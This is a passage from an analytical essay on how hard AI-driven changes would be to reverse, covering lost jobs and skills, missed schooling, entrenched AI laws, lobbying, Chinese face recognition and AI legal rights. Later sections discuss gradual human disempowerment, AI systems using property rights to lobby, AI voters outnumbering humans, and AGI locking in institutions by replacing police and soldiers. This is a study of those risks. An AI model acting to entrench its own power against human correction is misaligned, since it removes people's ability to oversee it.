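Call-centre employment has begun to shrink worldwide. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and that the decline had begun in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the Philippines, though, the industry association counted about 60,000 more contact-centre and business-process workers in 2025. New agents usually need only weeks of training, so companies that wanted human agents again could rebuild most of the workforce within months. But rehiring would not necessarily help the people who had left. In the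 middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Workers and towns after the jobs have gone

People who lose a long-held job often never regain their earlier earnings. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. About five years later, these workers were still earning roughly 25% less than they otherwise would have. Till von Wachter and colleagues later found that Americans who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s recession were earning about 20% less even after 15 to 20 years. Some of what these workers had built up, such as seniority and knowledge of a particular firm, was of no use to a new employer.

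The replacement of telephone operators is the closest precedent for AI, because a machine took over most of an occupation. Operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities before and after the change and found that young women who reached working age after it were just as likely to have jobs as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring more of them. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were more likely, ten years later, to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

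So far, AI seems to have led employers to keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. This may be easier on the people affected than layoffs would be. *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians, warns that starting work when jobs are scarce can leave lasting "scars" on earnings, but these usually fade sooner than the losses from a layoff. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less. The gap halved within five years and was gone after ten. The men recovered partly by moving to better employers once the economy improved, which would be harder if the junior jobs never came back.

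Hiring fewer beginners harms individuals less than laying off experienced staff does, but it does more damage to a profession's ability to replace workers who leave. It also attracts less opposition, because beginners who are never hired may not know that AI had anything to do with it.

A town can regain its jobs while many of the people who lost theirs do not recover. From the 1990s, imports from China closed factories in many American towns, and the growth in imports levelled off around 2010. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and two colleagues used employment records up to 2019 to follow both the places and the workers. The number of jobs in the affected places recovered completely after 2010, but the share of residents in work stayed low and factory employment kept falling. The researchers call the adjustment of places "generational". Most of the recovery came from people who had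 been too young to work when the imports arrived, and who took jobs in shops, hospitals and schools. Former factory workers seldom moved into these jobs, and few left town.

A tariff that stopped the imports in 2019 could not have reversed the job losses, because by then the workers were older, the machines had been sold and the suppliers had closed. Similarly, if a region loses its call centres or back offices to AI, the workers who lost their jobs may not find new ones, even if their children later find work there.

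### Children who miss a stage of learning

Children's lost learning can be harder to make up for than adults' lost property. In 2005, an earthquake in northern Pakistan closed schools near the fault line for about 14 weeks on average. Tahir Andrabi, Benjamin Daniels and Jishnu Das surveyed the area four years later. With the help of aid, public buildings had recovered, and adults near the fault line were doing as well as those further away. But children aged 3 to 15 when the earthquake struck still had lower test scores, and the gap was far larger than 14 weeks of missed lessons could explain. One possible reason is that teachers went back to the normal syllabus, so children who had missed the basics fell further behind every year. Children whose mothers had finished primary school did not have this gap.

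The effects of missed schooling can last for decades. David Jaume and Alexander Willén studied Argentines who had lost an average of 88 days of primary school to teacher strikes. In their thirties, the men earned about 3% less and the women about 2% less than they would have without the strikes. Their children also did slightly worse at school.

Attempts to repair the damage can come very late. From 1959 to 1964, Prince Edward County in Virginia kept its public schools closed rather than let black and white children learn together, and many black children had no formal schooling for years. In 2004, when most of them were in their late forties or older, the state created scholarships for them. Some used the money to finish school or go to college, which restored part of their education but not the careers they might have had.

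These cases probably overstate the harm AI could do, because a closed school also deprives children of teachers, friends and sometimes meals, which a pupil who uses a chatbot for every essay still has. The Pakistani results apply more directly to subjects in which each stage depends on the one before. A child who doesn't learn to organise a paragraph at nine will have teachers at fourteen who assume they already can, and may rely on the chatbot more as the work gets harder. A teenager can catch up with a year of extra lessons. An adult can still learn to write at forty, but with a job and children, the same lessons take much longer to fit in.

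### Whether AI could preserve the skill

One might object that AI can preserve a profession's knowledge after its practitioners have gone, and teach it to new ones when they are needed. In the example above, an AI tutor could replace many of the missing teachers, greatly easing the limit on trainees.

Whether AI can train new workers for a job depends on why people have stopped using AI to do it. If a court rules that only a human may decide asylum claims, AI can still teach the new caseworkers. If a hospital stops using an AI system because it misses tumours, trainees who learn from that system may miss the same ones. If a war, a cyberattack or unaffordable prices cut off access to AI, the AI tutor is lost too, unless someone has kept a copy that runs on local computers. This is also when a society most needs people who can do the job without AI.

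AI can also help before anything goes wrong, by interviewing experts, transcribing their explanations and organising old records. This material would remain if the AI were withdrawn, but it would leave out anything the experts cannot put into words or nobody has noticed. The manuals at the Fogbank plant did not mention the impurity, so an AI could not have learned about it from them. If the AI had also had detailed chemical measurements from the original process, it might have found the impurity in days rather than years.

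AI may have less to learn from in the professions whose loss would be hardest to reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it substitutes best for written knowledge and complements the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. If so, it replaces beginners first, while still depending on experts who were once beginners. One precaution is to keep hiring some beginners and have them do part of the work without AI. For example, 30 hospitals that each need only one new specialist every few years could share the cost of a single permanent training programme.

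### How long recovery would take

Occupations that people can learn in weeks, such as call-centre work, are fast to rebuild if employers want the workers. A profession that needs ten years of training is slow to restore after a few years of reduced hiring, and only later retirement or experts from abroad can shorten the wait much. After a hiring halt of about twenty years, restoring it takes a generation because so few teachers remain. Production know-how is slow to recover even if records, equipment or finished examples survive, as they did for Fogbank. If none survive, recovery could take a generation, and some details may be permanently lost.

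People who enter work at a bad time usually earn less than they otherwise would for five to ten years. Places that lose their main industry take about a generation to recover. Much of the loss is permanent for experienced workers who lose a career at 50 and for adults who missed years of school, even if the occupation later recovers and the schools reopen.

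## Laws and legal rights that are hard to repeal

A parliament can repeal a law in an afternoon if the right people agree, whereas rebuilding a lost profession takes years even if everyone wants it back. The number of people who must agree to a legal change varies enormously. A state office can end an AI trial with a letter, while an amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states.

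A rule is entrenched when repealing it is harder than passing it was. Lawmakers sometimes entrench a rule deliberately by requiring a larger majority to repeal it. More often, an ordinary rule becomes harder to repeal as people come to depend on it.

### How rules become entrenched

Suppose each of a chamber's 100 members independently has a 55% chance of supporting repeal. The chance of a simple majority is about 82%. The chance of getting 60 votes, the number usually needed to end debate in the US Senate, is about 18%, and the chance of a two-thirds majority is about 1%. Legislators vote with their parties, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how much a higher threshold can protect a rule that most members would like to drop.

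Requiring several bodies to agree also protects existing rules. If two houses and a president must all accept repeal, and each independently does so with probability one half, repeal passes with probability

(1/2)³ = 1/8,

or one time in eight. With five such bodies, it would pass one time in 32. A local ballot measure, like those against data centres, needs only the voters.

The three bodies are rarely independent. If one party controls them all, they tend to accept or refuse together, and the chance of repeal is closer to one half. Opponents of a law can also try again. If they had an independent one-in-eight chance every year, they would succeed within ten years about 74% of the time. But most of the people who blocked repeal last year are still in office this year, so the real chance is lower.

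These consent requirements protect whatever is already in place, including the absence of a rule. By themselves, they don't make a rule harder to repeal than it was to pass, because its supporters had to get the consent of the same three bodies.

Foreign governments must also agree to change a treaty, and some treaties bind a country even after it leaves. In 2016, Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but for 20 years after its exit the treaty still covers the investments they had already made there.

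Governments that repeal a rule may also have to compensate people who relied on it. In 2010, Germany allowed its nuclear power stations to run for longer but reversed that decision within a year, after the Fukushima accident. The constitutional court later ruled that owners who had invested because of the 2010 law had a right to compensation. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, partly for those investments.

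Finally, a law can create its own defenders. Political scientists call this policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as programmes changing the political conditions in which later policy is made. Paul Pierson developed the idea in the 1990s by studying how Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan tried to cut the welfare state. Suppose a subsidy pays 10,000 farmers $5,000 each and costs 50 million taxpayers $1 each. Each farmer has much more reason to defend the subsidy than any taxpayer has to oppose it.

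Pierson found that older programmes were harder to cut. Britain's earnings-related state pension had begun only in 1978, so few people were drawing much from it when Thatcher's government cut it in 1986. The much older American state pension remained largely intact under Reagan.

Laws that provide benefits are sometimes still repealed, at least in part. Scheffler (2024) examined important provisions of the Affordable Care Act (the American health insurance law of 2010) that Congress or the courts later removed or scaled back, some before they took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress scheduled for 2018, postponed twice and repealed in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes these reversals partly to trade-offs between getting a law passed and making it hard to repeal. Delaying an unpopular tax helps a bill pass, but gives opponents years to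 repeal the tax before anyone depends on the revenue.

### How long rules have lasted

Constitutions are deliberately made harder to repeal than other laws, yet most are short-lived. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that only half last more than 19 years. An earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, put the average since 1789 at 17 years. At a constant rate, a half-life of 19 years means that about 3.6% of constitutions end each year and about 2.6% last 100 years. The Local reported in 2014 that 14 out of 900, or 1.6%, had lasted that long, though many of the 900 were adopted less than 100 years earlier.

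Making a constitution very hard to amend can shorten its life, because people who cannot amend it may eventually replace the whole document. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute to how easy it is to change. Members of parliament propose an amendment in one parliamentary term and vote on it after the next election. Entrenching a rule therefore protects it better against ordinary politics than against a crisis, and does little against a ruler who can ignore the law.

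How long a constitution lasts is an imperfect guide to how long its individual rules last, because drafters often copy much of the old constitution into the new one. A single entrenched rule can also disappear while the rest of the constitution survives. The American states ratified a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, even though repeal needed the consent of three-quarters of them.

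Ordinary programmes do not always last either. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed American federal programmes created since 1971 and found that their survival depended heavily on how far the make-up of Congress had changed since it enacted them. Summarising their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4–5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60–66% of programmes get through the decade intact. Programmes are most vulnerable during this period, which fits Pierson's account of the British pension, and nearly all AI laws are still in it.

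### Whether sunset clauses end anything

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so agreement is needed to keep the law rather than to repeal it. If three bodies must all agree to renewal, and each independently does so with probability one half, the law survives one time in eight. The American ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Its opponents only had to prevent renewal and did not need enough votes to repeal it.

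Legislators often renew laws that are due to expire, however. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) examined practice in nine countries and concluded that such clauses had done little to reduce regulation. An approaching expiry date alerts a rule's supporters, who know the subject and have allies in ministries and interest groups, while officials whose job is to cut regulation have few allies. By 1982, 36 American states had some kind of sunset law, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes their experience as mixed, and some states repealed their sunset laws.

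*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of the Israeli parliament had expired. Legislators may have written many of them for temporary problems, so the finding does not show how often an expiry date ended a law that would otherwise have lasted.

The design of a sunset clause probably matters. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises a study by one of its staff, which credits sunset laws for state agencies with raising economic output per person by 27–60%. An effect that large is hard to believe. The institute's advice that legislators must be willing to let things expire is more plausible. In Tennessee, legislators can end a new administrative rule by doing nothing, because it lapses within a year unless they renew it.

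Sunset clauses may also lead to more laws. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with these clauses are more likely to pass. A legislature may therefore accept a law because it is temporary, and later renew it because people have come to rely on it.

### AI rules that one office can withdraw

Permissions that an agency grants to one company are the easiest AI rules to undo. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the AI makes dangerous mistakes, the state can stop the pilot without passing a law, and the patients can go back to a doctor.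 Stopping would be harder if clinics had already cut staff because they expected AI to do the prescribing.

Utah's 2024 AI law has a sunset clause. It was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027.

A national rule can be just as easy to withdraw if one person made it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, perhaps because it already had staff and working relationships with AI companies.

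### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, is an ordinary law, but it can be changed only if the European Commission proposes the change and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both accept it. On the assumptions above, all three would agree only one time in eight.

The first major amendment to the EU's AI Act passed easily. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it two weeks later (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before many of the rules it postponed would have started to apply.

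These rules cover "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applications. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that changed the dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

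The three bodies agreed so readily because they all faced the same approaching deadline and were postponing rules instead of repealing them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, points out that the amendment removed nothing already in force. It added two bans, on tools that make fake nude images of people and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time.

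The rules already in force are probably less likely to be repealed than the postponed ones. Companies that have paid to comply have less to gain from repeal and may prefer that new competitors face the same cost. Few people will defend a rule that has not taken effect, because nobody has benefited from it yet. Congress repealed the American tax on health plans after postponing it twice, and the high-risk rules could also be repealed if the standards are late again in 2027.

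### A federal law to override the states

Many American AI laws are state laws, which each state can repeal on its own. A federal law could take that choice away. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

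In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a narrower draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called it a "generational mistake". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that Congress had stalled on AI legislation by mid-September.

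Carson's word "generational" could fit even a three-year measure, because a temporary ban of that length has become permanent before. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from introducing taxes on internet access. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Internet companies and their customers had grown used to the exemption, and ending it would have looked like a new tax.

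An expiry date would still help the states. Supporters could keep the override only if the House, the Senate and the president agreed to it again, so opponents would need to win over just one of them. If the override were permanent, the states would need all three to agree to restore their powers.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit how governments can regulate AI. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars all three from demanding a foreign company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software. A regulator may still demand code for a specific investigation. It is less clear whether a government could require every company to submit its code for inspection before selling a high-risk AI system.

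In October 2023, the American government stopped supporting a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. But the clause in the 2020 agreement stayed in force. To remove it, the United States would need Mexico and Canada to agree, and they could ask for something in return. It could also leave the whole agreement with six months' notice, but this would put far more trade at risk than most governments would accept to remove one clause.

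Under its original terms, the agreement expires in 2036 unless all three governments extend it. The need for an extension gives each government an occasion to reopen the source-code clause, but also a reason not to let a minor dispute endanger the rest of the agreement.

### Legal rights for AI systems

AI systems have no general legal right to own property, make contracts or sue. Companies can do these things because they are legal persons, a status that isn't limited to humans. Several American states have ruled out this status for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024.

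If a country gave AI systems the right to own property and employ people, it might struggle to withdraw that right. After ten years, an AI system might have lenders, tenants and staff, all of whom would lose something if it stopped being a legal person, and some could demand compensation. It could also pay lobbyists and lawyers to defend its position. People who saw AI systems as conscious would oppose withdrawal on moral grounds, even if they had nothing to lose themselves.

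Voting rights for AI systems would be even harder to withdraw, because software can be copied until AI voters outnumber human ones. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If a country had 200 million human voters and one million AI voters, and the number of AI voters doubled every year, the AI voters would be the majority within eight years. Humans could then win a vote to withdraw the right only with support from some of the AI voters.

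Some supporters of AI rights want those rights to be hard to withdraw. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. That incentive depends on the system expecting to keep what it earns, so a right that a legislature could cancel at any time would give it little reason to cooperate.

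Refusing AI systems legal rights could also become hard to reverse. Companies that own AI systems profit from the systems' work and would lose money if the systems could refuse to work or demand payment. The longer these companies build their business on unpaid AI labour, the more they would have to lose. The systems could not vote on the question, just as Swiss women could not in 1959, when about two-thirds of the men who voted refused them the vote in national elections. Male voters did not approve it until 1971. If AI systems can suffer, granting them rights later would not undo what they had already suffered.

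History offers better evidence for the second worry than for the first. Rights have been taken from holders who lacked the power to prevent it. Women who owned enough property could vote in New Jersey from 1776 until 1807, when the legislature took the right away, and they did not regain it until 1920. Courts can withdraw rights from non-humans even faster. In March 2017, a court in northern India declared the rivers Ganges and Yamuna to be legal persons, and the country's Supreme Court suspended the ruling less than four months later.

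How hard a right is to withdraw depends largely on what its holders can do with it. A law against cruelty to AI systems would give them no money or votes, so a legislature could repeal it about as easily as any other statute. Rights to own property, and especially to vote, would help AI systems defend the rights they already had. A legislature that is unsure whether AI systems are conscious could start with protection from cruelty and delay the rest. It could also put an expiry date on a ban on AI legal personhood like Idaho's, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again.

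### When nobody makes a rule

Leaving a technology unregulated can also close off options, because people come to rely on the absence of a rule. In 1967, the US Supreme Court decided that a state could not make mail-order companies collect its sales tax if they had no presence there. The court upheld this decision in 1992, partly because a large industry had grown up relying on it, but said that Congress was free to change the rule by passing a law. Congress never did, and online shops came to rely on the rule too. The court overturned it in 2018, after 51 years.

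Courts may also treat an agency's long inaction as evidence that it has no power to act. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration said it could not regulate tobacco as companies ordinarily sold it, and Congress passed several tobacco laws on that basis. When the agency claimed the power in 1996, tobacco companies sued. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2000, citing this history, and Congress did not grant the power until 2009.

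AI companies are likewise building products where the law is unsettled. They trained their first large models on copyrighted books before any court had decided whether they needed permission. A rule requiring permission would have cost little when only a few laboratories trained such models. Today it could affect every business that uses the models, and many would oppose it. If an agency expects to regulate a use of AI, it can limit this problem by saying so early, because companies then have less reason to claim that they relied on its silence.

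### How long repeal would take

The times below assume that most voters want the change but that organised groups oppose it.

| Rule | Who must agree to undo it | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI pilot or executive order | One agency or official | Fast |
| State ban on AI personhood | State legislature and usually the governor | Fast to slow |
| EU AI Act | Commission, Parliament and Council | Fast for rules not yet in force; otherwise slow |
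| Permanent federal override of state AI laws | House, Senate and president | Slow |
| Source-code clause in a trade agreement | Every partner, unless one leaves | Slow |
| AI right to own property | Legislature, against the owners' opposition | Slow to generational |
| AI right to vote | Eventually, the AI voters themselves | Generational or permanent |
| Absence of a rule that an industry relies on | Legislature or highest court | Slow to generational |

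Repealing a law does not always undo its effects. If Congress overrode state AI laws for three years and then let the override lapse, the states could legislate again immediately. But they would still have to deal with whatever companies had built in the meantime, and they might have to replace officials who had left when there was nothing to enforce.

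## Effects that give their beneficiaries the power to block reversal

Some changes become harder to reverse because they strengthen the people who would lose from a reversal. A company that profits from weak regulation can spend some of that profit on keeping it weak, and a government that uses surveillance to prevent protests faces less pressure to end the surveillance. Vetoes and treaties help these groups block a reversal, but money and force can protect a change even when the law allows its repeal.

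### When a loop runs away

Suppose a new rule brings an industry an extra $100 million a year. The industry spends some of this on lobbying and wins a concession worth another $50 million, which pays for lobbying that wins $25 million more, and so on. The total is

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100/(1 − 0.5) = $200 million a year.

If each dollar of advantage leads to another *f* dollars, and *f* is less than 1, an initial gain of *A* grows to A/(1 − f). If *f* were 0.9, the industry's initial gain of $100 million a year would grow to $1 billion a year. If *f* were 1 or more, the gain would keep growing until something else stopped it.

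A loop can therefore exist without growing indefinitely, and opponents can weaken it. If voters resent the lobbying so much that every dollar won costs the industry 50 cents elsewhere, *f* is −0.5 and the original $100 million shrinks to about $67 million. Nobody has measured *f* for AI, but there is evidence about some links in the loop.

### Face recognition in Chinese cities

The most careful study of such a loop, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), tests whether unrest in China led local police to buy face recognition, and whether the purchases reduced later unrest. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts.

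Unrest led the agencies to buy more. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher beforehand, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. The economists checked this result using only the part of the unrest that local weather could predict, since weather can affect protests but is unlikely to affect police software purchases directly. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

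The purchases' effect on unrest is harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how much unrest broke out in weather that usually brings more of it. In prefectures whose security agencies had bought one standard deviation more face recognition than average, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Similar systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that policing caused the reduction, not richer or better-run local government. Where security agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half.

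The purchases strengthened the suppliers too. Companies that won their first security contract in an area with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, a 49% increase. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Police departments that had bought face recognition hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

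The evidence that face recognition reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, though it meets the usual standard in some other versions. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They measured unrest from quarter to quarter, not how long a government lasts.

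Switching off the cameras' software would be technically easy, and the Chinese government could probably order it within weeks, as it did with bitcoin mines. But the officials who could give the order benefit from fewer protests.

### AI companies' money in American politics

Companies in a democracy can try to influence lawmakers and elections, though they can't suppress their opponents. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

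The newer AI companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. More than half of their combined total came in the second quarter, when Anthropic also spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Google and Microsoft still spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but their spending was roughly the same as in earlier years.

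Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is tiny compared with its capital investments, so it could afford to lobby far more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links the third-quarter rise in lobbying spending to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. As with the Chinese police, opposition seems to have led to more spending to counter it.

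The companies' backers also spend money on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. It aims to block state AI rules and defeat lawmakers who promote them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

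The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

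The super PACs then changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, and so did their biggest general-election bet (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

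Candidates lose for many reasons, so these defeats do not prove that the money was wasted. A legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on Bores's race may still hesitate to propose an AI law. But there is little sign so far of a self-reinforcing loop. The spending helped make AI an election issue, and in the same month voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them.

### A concentrated industry and the people who depend on it

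An industry with a few large companies is easier to organise than one with many small ones. If a law is worth $1 billion a year to the industry, a company with 30% of the market gains $300 million and may pay for a campaign for it by itself. One of a thousand equal companies gains only $1 million and will probably leave the campaign to others.

According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with banks, investors and government agencies behind them. Parts of the hardware industry are even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Companies that make AI models compete more closely, and the rival super PACs show that these companies do not all want the same laws.

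The companies' allies may eventually do more than their lobbyists to block reversal. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on AI's growth. Part of such a bloc already exists in places like Loudoun County in Virginia, which gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres. Even residents who dislike the buildings and own no shares in AI companies can have a reason to oppose closing them, because closure would mean higher taxes or fewer teachers.

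### If institutions need people less

Today's AI systems have not made governments or employers independent of people, but much more capable systems might. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gives people some influence even in countries without free elections.

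In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and they would have less to spend unless they received money some other way. Companies would then have less reason to produce what people want.

Strikes could also lose some of their power over governments. If taxes on people's work brought in 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce would cut revenue by up to 40% while it lasted. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and people's work brought in only 10%, the same strike would cut revenue by up to 5%, and the government could more easily wait for the strikers to give up.

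Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers were ready to stop them, but local commanders let the march go ahead, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Replacing police and soldiers with machines that followed every order would remove this check. The fall in police hiring in China is a small step in that direction, though people still do the policing there.

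Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison supports part of their argument, but Norway is a counterexample because it was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969 and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also keep their benefits although they no longer work, partly because they vote.

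The two examples suggest that voting can protect people for some time after one kind of dependence has weakened. They are not conclusive, because Norway still needs workers, police and soldiers, and pensioners have children who work. Nobody knows how long voting would protect people if every kind of dependence weakened at once.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a democratic government to correct people's loss of economic influence could shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on the government for it. The payments would compensate people for losing their bargaining power without restoring it. In 2016, Alaska's governor halved the yearly dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans, however, could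 still vote the governor out and earn wages.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", because people would need influence to win it back. The conclusion follows if AI replaces people in nearly all of these roles and no group of people keeps control of it. It is much weaker if large areas of work still need people.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's objection that such a decline would provoke opposition has some support in history. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines that threatened their living, and in the 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were.

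Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly. This would make a single "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely. People in one country could also see that another had kept more control and demand the same.

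Resistance can fail, however. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest before it becomes a threat. They also think countries that hold back may lose economic and military power to those that don't.

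Protests could even speed up the adoption of AI surveillance. In China, unrest led security agencies to buy more of this technology, which reduced later unrest. Whether resistance leads to reversal or to more surveillance depends largely on whether the government can safely ignore it.

Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unnoticed decline hard to believe, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. The outcome probably depends heavily on timing. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. A strike would have cost the studios much less if AI could already write equally popular films. People are therefore most able to resist while they have lost only a little influence, but fewer of them see a reason to resist at that stage.

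### Institutions that AI enforces

An even longer-lasting change would require AI that could run and defend an institution by itself. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Today's systems do not meet this definition.

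They define lock-in differently from most economists, as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how a feature of the future will turn out in the long run. For example, lock-in occurs if, before a war, each of five constitutions has a 20% chance of governing the world in ten thousand years and, after the war, one of them has a 95% chance. They acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash choice from one that a society has thought about carefully.

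They argue that AGI could keep an institution loyal to almost any set of goals for millions of years. A written constitution can't do this alone, because judges disagree about what it means and officials may ignore it. An AI system could learn the founders' intentions in great detail and apply them to new cases. Other AI systems could then do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution wouldn't depend on human staff to obey.

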